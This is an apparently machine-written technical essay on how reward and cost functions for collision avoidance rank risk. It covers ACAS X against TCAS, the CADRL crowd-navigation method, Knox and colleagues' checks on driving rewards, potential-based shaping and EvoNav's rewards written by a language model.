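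Over 20 s, these small accelerations add up to a standard deviation of about 220 feet in the relative altitude of two aircraft. Even if both aircraft are level at the same altitude 20 s before closest approach, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of passing within 100 feet of each other vertically.

To solve the MDP with a table, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos divide altitude into intervals of 100 feet, vertical speed into intervals of 250 feet per minute and τ into intervals of one second, which gives 8.7 million states. Every step in the coarse cart model ended exactly on an allowed value, but aircraft usually end up between grid points, so the prototype splits the probability between the neighbouring points. For instance, a relative altitude of 40 feet becomes 0 feet with probability 0.6 and 100 feet with probability 0.4. This keeps the average at 40 feet but adds some randomness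 that real aircraft don't have.

The objective is to minimise the expected sum of these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 150 m and 30 m). The costs here are negative rewards in a single sum, whereas a constrained MDP has a separate cost signal. If we ignore later changes, a first advisory is worth issuing when it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the cost values somewhat arbitrarily, keeping the cost of an alert low relative to that of a near collision.

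### Computing the logic table

The calculation starts at closest approach. With no time left, the expected cost J₀(s) is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. The cost with k seconds left follows from the cost with k − 1 seconds left:

J_k(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J_{k−1}(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation with costs instead of rewards. It needs no discount factor because every encounter ends, and only one sweep for each second because τ always falls by one. A single processor core did the calculation in less than a minute and produced a 263 MB table.

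The table stores the expected cost of every advisory in every state. In flight the aircraft is usually between grid points, so the software has to interpolate these costs. It couldn't interpolate if the table stored only the best advisory, because an average of "climb" and "descend" would be meaningless. In one simulated encounter, the interpolated costs were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system issued a descend advisory.

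The computed policy surprised some TCAS engineers. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, the new logic delays its alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. An early alert would give the pilot more time but might send the aircraft the wrong way.

The policy also issues no new advisory in the last 5 s. In the model, no pilot can respond that quickly, so an alert would add 0.01 to the cost without preventing anything. The policy is again optimal for its transition model, but it would give no help to a real pilot who could respond in 3 s.

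Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos corrected it by giving the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding each second, which makes the average delay 5 s. The system then no longer knows whether the pilot is responding, so it keeps a belief b over the possible values of s_RA and updates it from the aircraft's vertical speed. It chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost under that belief:

π(b) = the advisory a that minimises Σ b(s) J(s, a)

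This approximation, called QMDP, takes much less computation than solving the full POMDP. It assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it never chooses an action to gain information. This limitation matters little here because the system receives new measurements every second, whichever advisory it issues.

The model so far covers only head-on encounters. Adding horizontal motion directly would have required more than a terabyte of storage. But advisories affect only vertical motion, so the prototype solves two smaller problems. The first gives J_k(s_c, a), the expected cost of an advisory in vertical state s_c if the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in k seconds. The second gives D_k(s_u), the probability that this happens in exactly k seconds, given the horizontal state s_u. During flight the system combines the two:

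J(s, a) = Σ D_k(s_u) J_k(s_c, a)

Another term covers aircraft that don't come that close within the next 40 s. The two tables take up about 500 MB. A ground robot usually can't split its problem like this, because it avoids people by changing the same horizontal motion that determines when they meet.

### Results against TCAS, and current status

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a million encounters of each kind, with these totals:

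| | Prototype, head-on | TCAS, head-on | Prototype, 3D | TCAS, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions | 3 | 169 | 2 | 101 |
| Encounters with an alert | 690,406 | 994,317 | 540,113 | 994,640 |
| Reversals | 9,569 | 197,315 | 1,242 | 193,582 |

The prototype was safer and issued fewer alerts, but the test favoured it because the encounters came from the same random-acceleration model as its table. The researchers had also set up the encounters to be dangerous, so the counts are poor estimates of rates in real airspace.

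A harder test used an encounter model built from nine months of radar recordings. The best version of the prototype had a near-collision rate of 0.09 per cent, compared with 1.13 per cent for TCAS, and both issued alerts in about 93 per cent of encounters. The prototype's advantage fell from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of 13, which is still large for a policy computed from a different model.

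They also tried the robust form of the Bellman equation, which takes the worst of three levels of random acceleration at each step. This cut the near-collision rate to 0.03 per cent but raised the share of encounters with alerts to 96 per cent. When the penalty for an alert was ten times as high, the robust version's near-collision rate was 0.29 per cent and it alerted in 83 per cent of encounters. The designer can balance safety against alerts by changing this penalty and recomputing the table.

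Developers used this freedom heavily. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe six rounds in which experts reviewed simulated encounters, asked for changes and reviewed the new results. The tuned system had 40 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS. Its risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 0.048, compared with 0.0896 for TCAS. That is a reduction of about 46 per cent. (The article also mentions a 54 per cent improvement in safety, which seems to be the share of the risk that remains.)

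ACAS X did worse than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more advisories, an increase of over a third. The encounter model did not explicitly include these approaches. In a model of random accelerations, an aircraft flying close alongside may turn or climb at any moment, but on a parallel approach both crews intend to keep to their own paths.

Regulators now permit the airliner version, ACAS Xa, but it is unclear how many aircraft carry it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, standards bodies completed the technical standard in 2018 and European regulators approved the system for their airspace in March 2025. The Federation also says ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but that may be premature. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation from September 2023, reported that nobody had yet received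 or applied for certification under the US standard (Maggard, 2023). A year after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac in Washington, FlightGlobal reported that a US bill to press the FAA for a plan for widespread adoption had still not become law.

The Potomac collision also exposed a limit that a better table would not remove. TCAS and ACAS Xa both suppress climb and descend advisories at low height, so either would have given the crew only a traffic alert. In MDP terms, the set of permitted actions A(s) near the ground contains no advisory that changes the flight path. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype system for helicopters would have alerted the helicopter's crew to the traffic 73 s before the collision.

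### The freezing robot problem

Random accelerations are a tolerable model of an aircraft that is not trying to avoid anyone, but a poor model of a pedestrian, who has a destination and makes room for others.

Suppose a robot and a person, each 0.6 m wide, approach each other in a corridor 3 m wide. The person is walking down the middle, with 1.2 m of free space on either side, and could drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. After 1.2 s the person could be 0.6 m further left or right, so the robot might touch them anywhere across the corridor. If the two will meet later than that, a planner that avoids every place the person could be finds no way past, and the robot stops.

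This is called the *freezing robot problem*. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) takes the term from earlier work by Trautman and Krause on dense crowds. The problem is closely related to the excessive alerts that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expect from any aircraft system that plans for every possible path. Better sensors don't solve it, because the uncertainty is about what the person will do next. More accurate predictions help only up to a point, because a dense enough crowd can block every route even if the robot knows exactly where each person will go.

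People get through such crowds because they adjust to one another. A planner can copy this by estimating where everyone is going and computing compatible paths, but it has to repeat the calculation whenever new measurements arrive. Simple reactive rules are fast but account for only the next step. CADRL, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, does the demanding computation in advance by training a neural network to estimate how good each situation is. The robot then needs only a quick comparison of possible next moves.

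### CADRL: the state, the actions and a transition model that changes

The state contains 14 numbers that describe a robot and one other agent, which may be a robot or a person. Nine describe the robot: its position (two numbers), velocity (two), radius, goal (two), preferred speed and heading. The other five are the other agent's position, velocity and radius. The state omits the other agent's goal, preferred speed and heading because the robot can't observe them, so the problem is partially observable.

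Before the network receives the state, the software rotates and shifts the coordinates so that the robot is at the origin and its goal lies along the x-axis. The same encounter in another part of the room then gives the same input. The new coordinates leave 11 independent numbers, and the software computes four more from them, such as the distance between the agents.

An action is a velocity in any direction, at any speed up to the preferred one. At each step the robot chooses among 25 fixed candidates and 10 random ones. The basic model assumes that the robot reaches the chosen velocity at once, so stopping takes no distance, whereas a robot with the cart's brakes would need 0.56 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that limits how sharply the robot can turn, but not how hard it can brake.

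The transition model is the difficult part because the next state depends on what the other agent does as well as on the robot's own motion, which is simple. Chen and colleagues assume *reciprocity*, meaning that both agents follow the same policy. The transition model therefore changes as the robot learns its policy, which also happens whenever several robots learn at once. Even so, training converged in all three of their runs, with similar results.

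When choosing an action, the robot replaces the unknown transition model with a guess. It assumes that the other agent will keep its average velocity from the last half second for one more second. It then picks the action a that maximises

R(s, a) + γ^(Δt·v_pref) V(ŝ′)

where Δt is 1 s, v_pref is the preferred speed, ŝ′ is the predicted next state and V is the network's estimate of its value. The constant-velocity assumption applies only to that one second. Everything later is contained in V, which the network learned from agents that do react to each other.

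If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s stops abruptly, even a one-second prediction of their position can be wrong by up to 1.5 m. The robot can correct its plan at the next sensor update, but the action it has already started was based on the wrong position.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Chen and colleagues begin with a constrained problem. The robot should minimise its expected time t_g to reach the goal:

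minimise E[t_g] subject to ‖pₜ − p̃ₜ‖ ≥ r + r̃ at every time t

Here p and p̃ are the positions of the two agents, and r and r̃ are their radii. The condition requires that the agents never overlap. It assigns no penalty to a collision, because a path with a collision isn't a solution.

The constraint then disappears. In the MDP that the network actually learns from, a reward function takes its place:

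| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision (d below 0) | −0.25 |
| Gap d below 0.2 m | −0.1 − d/2 |
| Robot at its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

As with the cart, a collision now incurs a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Such replacements are common because reinforcement learning needs a score, but a solution to the second problem may not satisfy the first.

The gap d is the smallest distance between the two agents over the next second, again assuming that the other agent keeps its velocity. The reward can therefore penalize a collision that never happens because the other agent turns away, or fail to penalize one that the other agent causes by turning towards the robot.

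The discount factor provides the incentive to hurry, since no term in the table depends on time. Reaching the goal after t seconds is worth γ^(t·v_pref). With γ = 0.97 and a preferred speed of 1 m/s, arrival is worth 0.74 after 10 s and 0.69 after 12 s. Including the preferred speed in the exponent keeps the values of slow robots from becoming very small.

The near-miss penalty appears to contain a sign error. As printed, it grows as the gap widens, so a robot that passes at 0.19 m loses almost twice as much as one that nearly touches. The group's next version of the method, in Everett, Chen and How (2018), in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has a plus sign and a smaller coefficient. The three possibilities compare as follows:

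| Gap | −0.1 − d/2 (2016, as printed) | −0.1 + d/2 (sign reversed) | −0.1 + 0.05d (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 0.10 m | −0.150 | −0.050 | −0.095 |
| 0.19 m | −0.195 | −0.005 | −0.091 |
| 0.20 m or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the sign reversed, the 2016 penalty falls smoothly to zero at exactly 0.2 m, so the printed sign is most likely a misprint. The trained robots' behaviour can't confirm this, because they learned to pass at about 0.2 m, which is the closest distance without a penalty under all three formulas. The 2018 formula has the right sign but is nearly flat, so a robot that has already come within 0.2 m reduces its penalty only slightly by moving a few centimetres away.

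The printed reward is also incomplete. During training, Chen and colleagues subtract a further 0.1 if an agent reaches its goal with less than 1 s of delay while the other is delayed by more than 2 s. Without this term, agents often drove straight toward their goals and relied on the others to yield. Anyone who copied only the printed reward would probably train a robot that yields much less often.

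### What the 26 per cent improvement measures

Chen and colleagues compared CADRL with ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a standard reactive method. At each step, ORCA chooses the collision-free velocity closest to the agent's preferred velocity. They first trained CADRL's network on 500 trajectories generated by ORCA, then improved it through self-play.

The test had 100 random layouts for each of four group sizes, in square rooms 4 to 7 m wide. All agents in a layout used the same method. The measure was extra time, meaning the delay compared with travelling straight to the goal at the preferred speed. These are the results in seconds:

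| Agents | ORCA, average | CADRL, average | ORCA, 75th percentile | CADRL, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.33 | 0.70 |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of more than 26 per cent in the time to reach the goal. This matches the smallest gain at the 75th percentile, where the delay with two agents fell from 0.45 to 0.33 s. The percentage applies only to the delay. A 4 m trip at 1 m/s would take 4.33 s instead of 4.45 s, a reduction of less than 3 per cent. With four or eight agents, the delay at the same percentile fell by about half, which suggests that the method helps most when agents have to cooperate repeatedly.

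Chen and colleagues give no collision rate for these tests, but they do report the smallest gap between agents in each run, averaged over runs. With eight agents, this average was 0.17 m for CADRL and 0.11 m for ORCA. CADRL agents therefore kept further apart on average, but in at least some runs they came closer than 0.2 m, which their reward penalises.

The tests also fully satisfied the reciprocity assumption, because every agent ran the same software. Chen and colleagues show one example with an agent that walks straight ahead and never yields, which the CADRL robot avoided by swerving further. This is encouraging, but one success doesn't show how often the robot would fail among inattentive people.

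### The 2018 successor

Everett and colleagues explain that the group abandoned the one-second prediction because training did not converge with a shorter or longer interval, and they had no theoretical reason for choosing one second. The constant-velocity assumption also becomes less accurate as a crowd grows, because people have to react to more neighbours.

The new network outputs a probability for each action, so the robot no longer predicts the next state before choosing one. The network still learns how others behave, but only from the outcomes of simulated episodes. Some of the simulated agents follow the learned policy, some ignore everyone and some stand still. This mix relaxes the reciprocity assumption, although none of the three kinds behaves quite like a pedestrian.

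The original state can describe only one other agent, so CADRL handled a group by evaluating each neighbour separately and choosing the action with the best worst-case result. The new recurrent network processes the neighbours one after another, with the nearest last, and combines them into a fixed-length summary, so it can account for any number of people at once.

| | CADRL, 2016 | Successor, 2018 |
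|---|---|---|
| Robot's own state | Position, velocity, radius, goal, preferred speed, heading | Distance to goal, preferred speed, heading, radius |
| State of each other agent | Position, velocity, radius | The same, plus distance and combined radius |
| Actions | 35 candidate velocities | 11 combinations of speed and turn |
| Prediction of others | Constant velocity for 1 s | None |
| Collision | −0.25 | −0.25 |
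| Gap below 0.2 m | −0.1 − d/2 as printed | −0.1 + 0.05d |
| Goal | +1 | +1 |

The state, the actions and the learning algorithm changed in two years, while the rewards for a collision and for reaching the goal stayed the same. Safety terms in the reward have remained common since then, though their form varies. Yang and colleagues, for example, penalize commands that a safety filter has to correct.

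Unlike the first paper, the 2018 study reports failures. Everett and colleagues ran 500 random layouts for each group size and compared the new policy with an intermediate version from 2017, which could observe at most three neighbours. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which agents collided, and the percentage in which one got stuck before reaching its goal:

| Agents | 2017: collision | 2017: stuck | 2018: collision | 2018: stuck |
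|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 14.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Total failures with ten agents fell from 20.8 to 4.0 per cent, mostly because far fewer agents got stuck. Collisions did not fall consistently. With four or five agents, the older policy had no collisions in 1,000 layouts and the new one had nine. With eight agents, collisions doubled from 8 to 16, although this could be chance. In these cases the new policy gets stuck less often but collides more often, and a single success rate would not show this difference. For a robot among people, colliding is worse than getting stuck, since a stuck robot can wait for help.

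After training with at most four agents, the new policy had collisions in 8.6 per cent of the ten-agent layouts. Further training with up to ten agents cut this to 2.4 per cent, without any change to the reward. A policy's collision rate therefore depends on its training as well as on the formulation, and can't be calculated from the −0.25 collision penalty alone.

Everett and colleagues also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot, which moved among pedestrians at walking speed using a 2D laser scanner and three cameras. They say it navigated safely in many challenging situations but give no collision or success rates for these runs.

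## Does the reward rank motions as people would?

A reward function scores each step, and the return adds up these scores over a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one trip. A reward function therefore ranks all possible trajectories. It also ranks gambles between them, because learning algorithms maximise the average return. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives an example in which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Most people would rank the three in the same order. But a drive with a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked, although few people would ride in a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

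The coarse cart model has the same problem. When the cart is at rest half a metre from the obstacle, staying put has a return of −10. Setting off has a return of 7.1 if the cart then stops in time and −10.9 if it crashes, so it has the higher expected return whenever the chance of stopping in time is more than 5 per cent.

Much of this comes from the penalty of −1 per step, which the cart also receives while standing still. Without it, the three returns are 0, 9 and −9, and setting off is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step can therefore change the ranking when trips differ in length, while multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes it.

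### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. (A journal published the study in 2023.) For ten of the papers they reconstructed the whole problem in detail, usually with help from the original authors. They propose eight checks:

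| Check | What it looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | At least 13 of 19 reward a way of driving |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that people would rank the other way round | 7 of 9 fail |
| Risk tolerance | A reward that favours driving at a risk people would reject | 9 of 9 fail |
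| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | One mild case, a racing car that keeps to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward omits, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | The same damage counted twice, for instance as a collision and as a repair bill | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward that the designer adjusted until the car drove well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
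| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, time step or termination | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward function has a fault. The last four are only warnings.

Trial and error may explain why the papers contain so few obvious loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. But the designer then fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of test roads. Knox describes a later experiment in which experts wrote rewards for a simple grid game about finding food and water. One participant tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm, then chose another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. Most of the experts (83 per cent) chose rewards by ranking the states from good to bad, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. This mistake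 is easy to make because sensible scores for individual states can still add up to a bad ranking of trips.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compare a trajectory in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. They assume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. The comparison is possible for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, collisions appear to be impossible), and seven of the nine give the crash a higher return.

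One of the seven rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 points when the car is fully out of its lane and at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, the estimated returns are 1,003 for a successful trip, 501 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked.

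A larger collision penalty doesn't always help. Another of the seven deducts 50 points for a crash, but also penalises the car at every step it drives below the desired speed. A parked car ends with about −3,700 points, while one that crashes halfway has about +175.

These estimates ignore discounting and depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. Most of the differences are so large that other reasonable assumptions would not reverse them. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

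Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related failure when something blocks the road. If the car loses points for every second of waiting, it loses more points for a long enough wait than for a crash. In the coarse cart model, without discounting, the cart loses 11 points for a collision and 2 points per second of waiting. If the way to the unloading point never clears, the cart loses more points by waiting longer than 5.5 seconds than by crashing.

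Their review also points out that a fixed collision penalty is the same for a slow bump as for a fast impact with a pedestrian. A reward can therefore rank the parked car correctly and still rank different crashes badly.

### The risk at which driving breaks even

The two rewards that pass the preference check fail the next one, which compares gambles. Given three trajectories in the order crash, parked, success, there is some success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

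G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

The reward function ranks driving above staying parked if the chance of success is higher than p, so the break-even collision risk is 1 − p.

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The estimated returns are −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. Driving and waiting therefore score equally when p, the probability of success, is 0.835. Driving scores better if fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a collision.

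To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and the crash itself happens halfway, so for a route of length L

distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

The intersection route is about 20 m long, which gives 0.11 km per collision. The other reward is from LeTS-Drive, a method for driving through crowds. It deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at speed v, so faster impacts cost more. Its p is 0.962, or 1.02 km per collision on a 40 m route. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the v² term. The printed p is correct for the full formula, which gives about −2,342.)

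The human comparison is the rate of police-reported collisions for American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards requires driving to be safer than this estimate for a drunk teenager before it scores higher than staying parked. Even under LeTS-Drive, the strictest, driving would score higher than staying parked at about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

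Training continues to reduce collisions well below the indifference point if the car can avoid them without sacrificing much time or progress, so the indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. It matters most when the risk is hard to reduce, for example on an icy road. Many people would then stay at home, but these rewards would favor driving.

The check also needs a figure from people to compare with, but they rarely state how many crashes they would accept per kilometre. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, using figures that governments already publish. For instance, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. Using money would put fuel, delay and injury in the same unit, but someone would still have to decide what each is worth.

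### The objection that a heavy penalty stops the robot

A practical reason to keep collision penalties low is that high ones can stop a robot from learning to drive. Suppose the reward is +1 for a successful trip and −99 for a crash, so that a trip is worthwhile only if the collision risk is below 1 per cent. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −49 per trip, while staying put gives 0. The learner may therefore stop moving before it drives well, and then it gets no more driving experience.

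Knox and colleagues accept that a collision penalty can stop a robot from moving, but they don't accept that the task itself should therefore be lenient about collisions. Whether the penalty has this effect depends on how good the robot's current policy is, whereas the true reward describes what people want and should stay the same throughout training. They suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. The small penalty is then a temporary training aid, and the final policy is optimised for the true reward.

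This seems right in principle. In 2021, however, they left it to future work to show that learning works with a reward that passes their first three checks. Gradually raising the penalty also requires a true value to raise it to, and most designers of these rewards never specified one.

### Applying the check to CADRL

Knox and colleagues did not examine CADRL, the crowd-navigation method whose reward gives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, so the following arithmetic is not theirs. It assumes no discounting, a return of zero for staying put and no near-miss penalties along the way. The indifference point then satisfies

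0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.25)

which gives p = 0.2. A trip is worth taking at a collision risk of up to 80 per cent. Discounting hardly changes this. If the goal is 10 s away at 1 m/s and a crash would happen after 5 s, the break-even risk is 77 per cent.

The 2018 successor has the same two rewards but collided far less often than this, presumably because it could avoid the other agents without giving up much.

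Many later designs also reward progress towards the goal. Suppose a designer adds a progress reward to CADRL's, worth D in total over a complete trip. A successful trip now earns 1 + D. A crash halfway earns D/2 − 0.25, because the robot keeps the reward for the first half. The break-even collision risk rises to (1 + D)/(1.25 + D/2):

| Progress reward for a full trip | Return for success | Return for a crash halfway | Break-even collision risk |
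|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.15 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.05 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.25 | A certain crash beats staying put |

If the designer sets the progress reward per metre, D grows with trip length while the collision penalty stays fixed. At 0.05 per metre, the reward passes the preference check for trips shorter than 10 m and fails it for longer ones. A reward that worked in a small test room may therefore need a new collision penalty for a long corridor.

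Progress rewards can also misrank trips that involve no collision. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before starting. Both make the same average progress, but most commuters would much prefer the second.

### Shaping, and the bicycle that rode in circles

Designers mostly add progress rewards to speed up learning. A robot that earns nothing until it reaches the goal may wander for a long time before it learns that the goal is rewarded. A *shaping reward* F guides it along the way, so the learner receives R + F instead of the true reward R. The driving papers include shaping rewards for staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. Such rewards often encourage good behavior, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving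 away from someone walking erratically beside the road.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a classic failure. They rewarded a learner on a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every circle leads towards the goal and so each lap earned more reward.

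Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right, a move to the right followed by one back to the left earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can repeat this forever and eventually earn more than the goal's 100 points. If the designer deducts a further 3 points for each move to the left, the two moves lose 2 points in total, as they did before shaping.

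### Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, generalise this remedy. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, for instance minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trip that ends in state s_T after T steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

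[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of the trip, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping then changes the return of every trip from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of trips and gambles and the break-even collision risk stay the same.

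The Bellman equation leads to the same conclusion. Let Q⋆(s, a) be the best average return available after taking action a in state s. Then

Q⋆(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q⋆(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

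This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is Q⋆ − Φ. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

The potential must be zero in every state that ends the episode, including a collision. The progress reward in the CADRL example shows why. Without discounting, it already has the potential-based form, with Φ equal to the progress reward earned so far. When D is 1, a crash halfway ends the episode at a potential of 0.5. The robot keeps those 0.5 points, so a crash ranks above staying put. If the designer sets Φ to zero at both the collision and the goal, the learner still receives the progress reward along the way, but the last step of each trip takes it back. A crash is then worth −0.25 again, a success is worth 1, and the break-even risk returns to 80 per cent.

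Because of discounting, a robot can receive a positive shaping reward for standing still. With γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal in metres, the reward at 10 m is +0.1 per step. The discounted sum of these rewards over unlimited time is 10, exactly the −Φ(s₀) that every other trip from the same place receives, so the reward is not a mistake, though a designer might remove it as one.

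Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, without further knowledge of the MDP, any shaping reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that this proof relies on an assumption about the transition model, and that later work weakened the assumption. A designer who knows the robot's dynamics may therefore find other shaping rewards that are harmless for that robot.

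The best potential would be the optimal value function V⋆. Every state would then have an optimal value of zero under the shaped reward, so the learner would need to compare only immediate rewards. But knowing V⋆ would already make training unnecessary. Distance to the goal is a common substitute, although *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that it suits only simple goal-reaching tasks.

### Why a discomfort penalty is different

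CADRL's penalty for coming within 0.2 m of another agent is not potential-based, because the robot loses points at every step it spends too close and doesn't get them back when it moves away. If the penalty is 0.05 per step, a robot that stays too close for three steps loses 0.15. Without discounting, a potential of −0.05 for being too close would deduct 0.05 when the robot came too close and return it when the robot moved away, for a total of zero. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction for walking robots: direct shaping adds the value of the potential Φ to the reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards only improvements in Φ.

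The discomfort penalty can therefore change which route is best. If people dislike having a robot pass so close, this is as it should be, because the penalty is part of the true reward and the designer has to weigh it against the other outcomes. In the 2018 version, a robot 0.1 m from someone loses 0.095 per step. If it spends 14 steps at that distance and then reaches its goal, its undiscounted return is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33. That is lower than the −0.25 for colliding immediately, although nearly everyone would prefer the trip without a collision.

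### Rewards written by a language model

Newer methods automate reward design. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for crowd navigation as short programs. Its search keeps eight candidates and tests them in three stages, each requiring more computation than the last.

The first stage resembles the preference check. It takes 100 recorded scenarios with ten robot trajectories each and ranks the trajectories by a fixed rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. It scores each candidate reward by how closely the reward's ranking matches this one. Over ten rounds, the language model modifies and combines the candidates, using their scores as feedback. The second stage trains a small policy with each candidate for 8,000 steps, and the language model then revises the reward based on the results, 16 times in all. The third stage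 does the same with full policies, for 10 million steps and three rounds.

They compared the result with CrowdNav++, which has a handwritten reward, using the same network. The simulated people could change their destinations during a trip:

| | Handwritten reward | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89.35% | 93.22% |
| Collision | 7.88% | 4.47% |
| Timeout | 2.77% | 2.31% |
| Intrusion time ratio | 4.18 | 7.71 |
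| Average closest distance to people | 0.44 m | 0.42 m |

Collisions fell by over 40 per cent with the new policy, but the robot spent nearly twice as much of its time in places where people were about to walk. The paper's illustration instead suggests that the older policy intrudes on people and the new one keeps well away from them. The simulated people reacted to each other but never to the robot, so the results don't cover pedestrians who step aside.

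Most of the improvement came from the later stages. After the first stage alone, the collision rate was 7.60 per cent, hardly better than with the handwritten reward. Ranking recorded trajectories correctly was apparently not enough to train a much safer robot.

The search starts from a simple reward with +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and a progress term. If the progress term gives 2 points per metre gained towards the goal, as seems to be the intention, an 8 m trip scores 26 points and a crash halfway scores −12. Attempting the trip then scores better on average than staying put as long as the collision risk is below 68 per cent. This threshold rises to 94 per cent for a trip across the diagonal of the 12 m square room, and on trips of more than 20 m even a certain crash halfway would score better than staying put.

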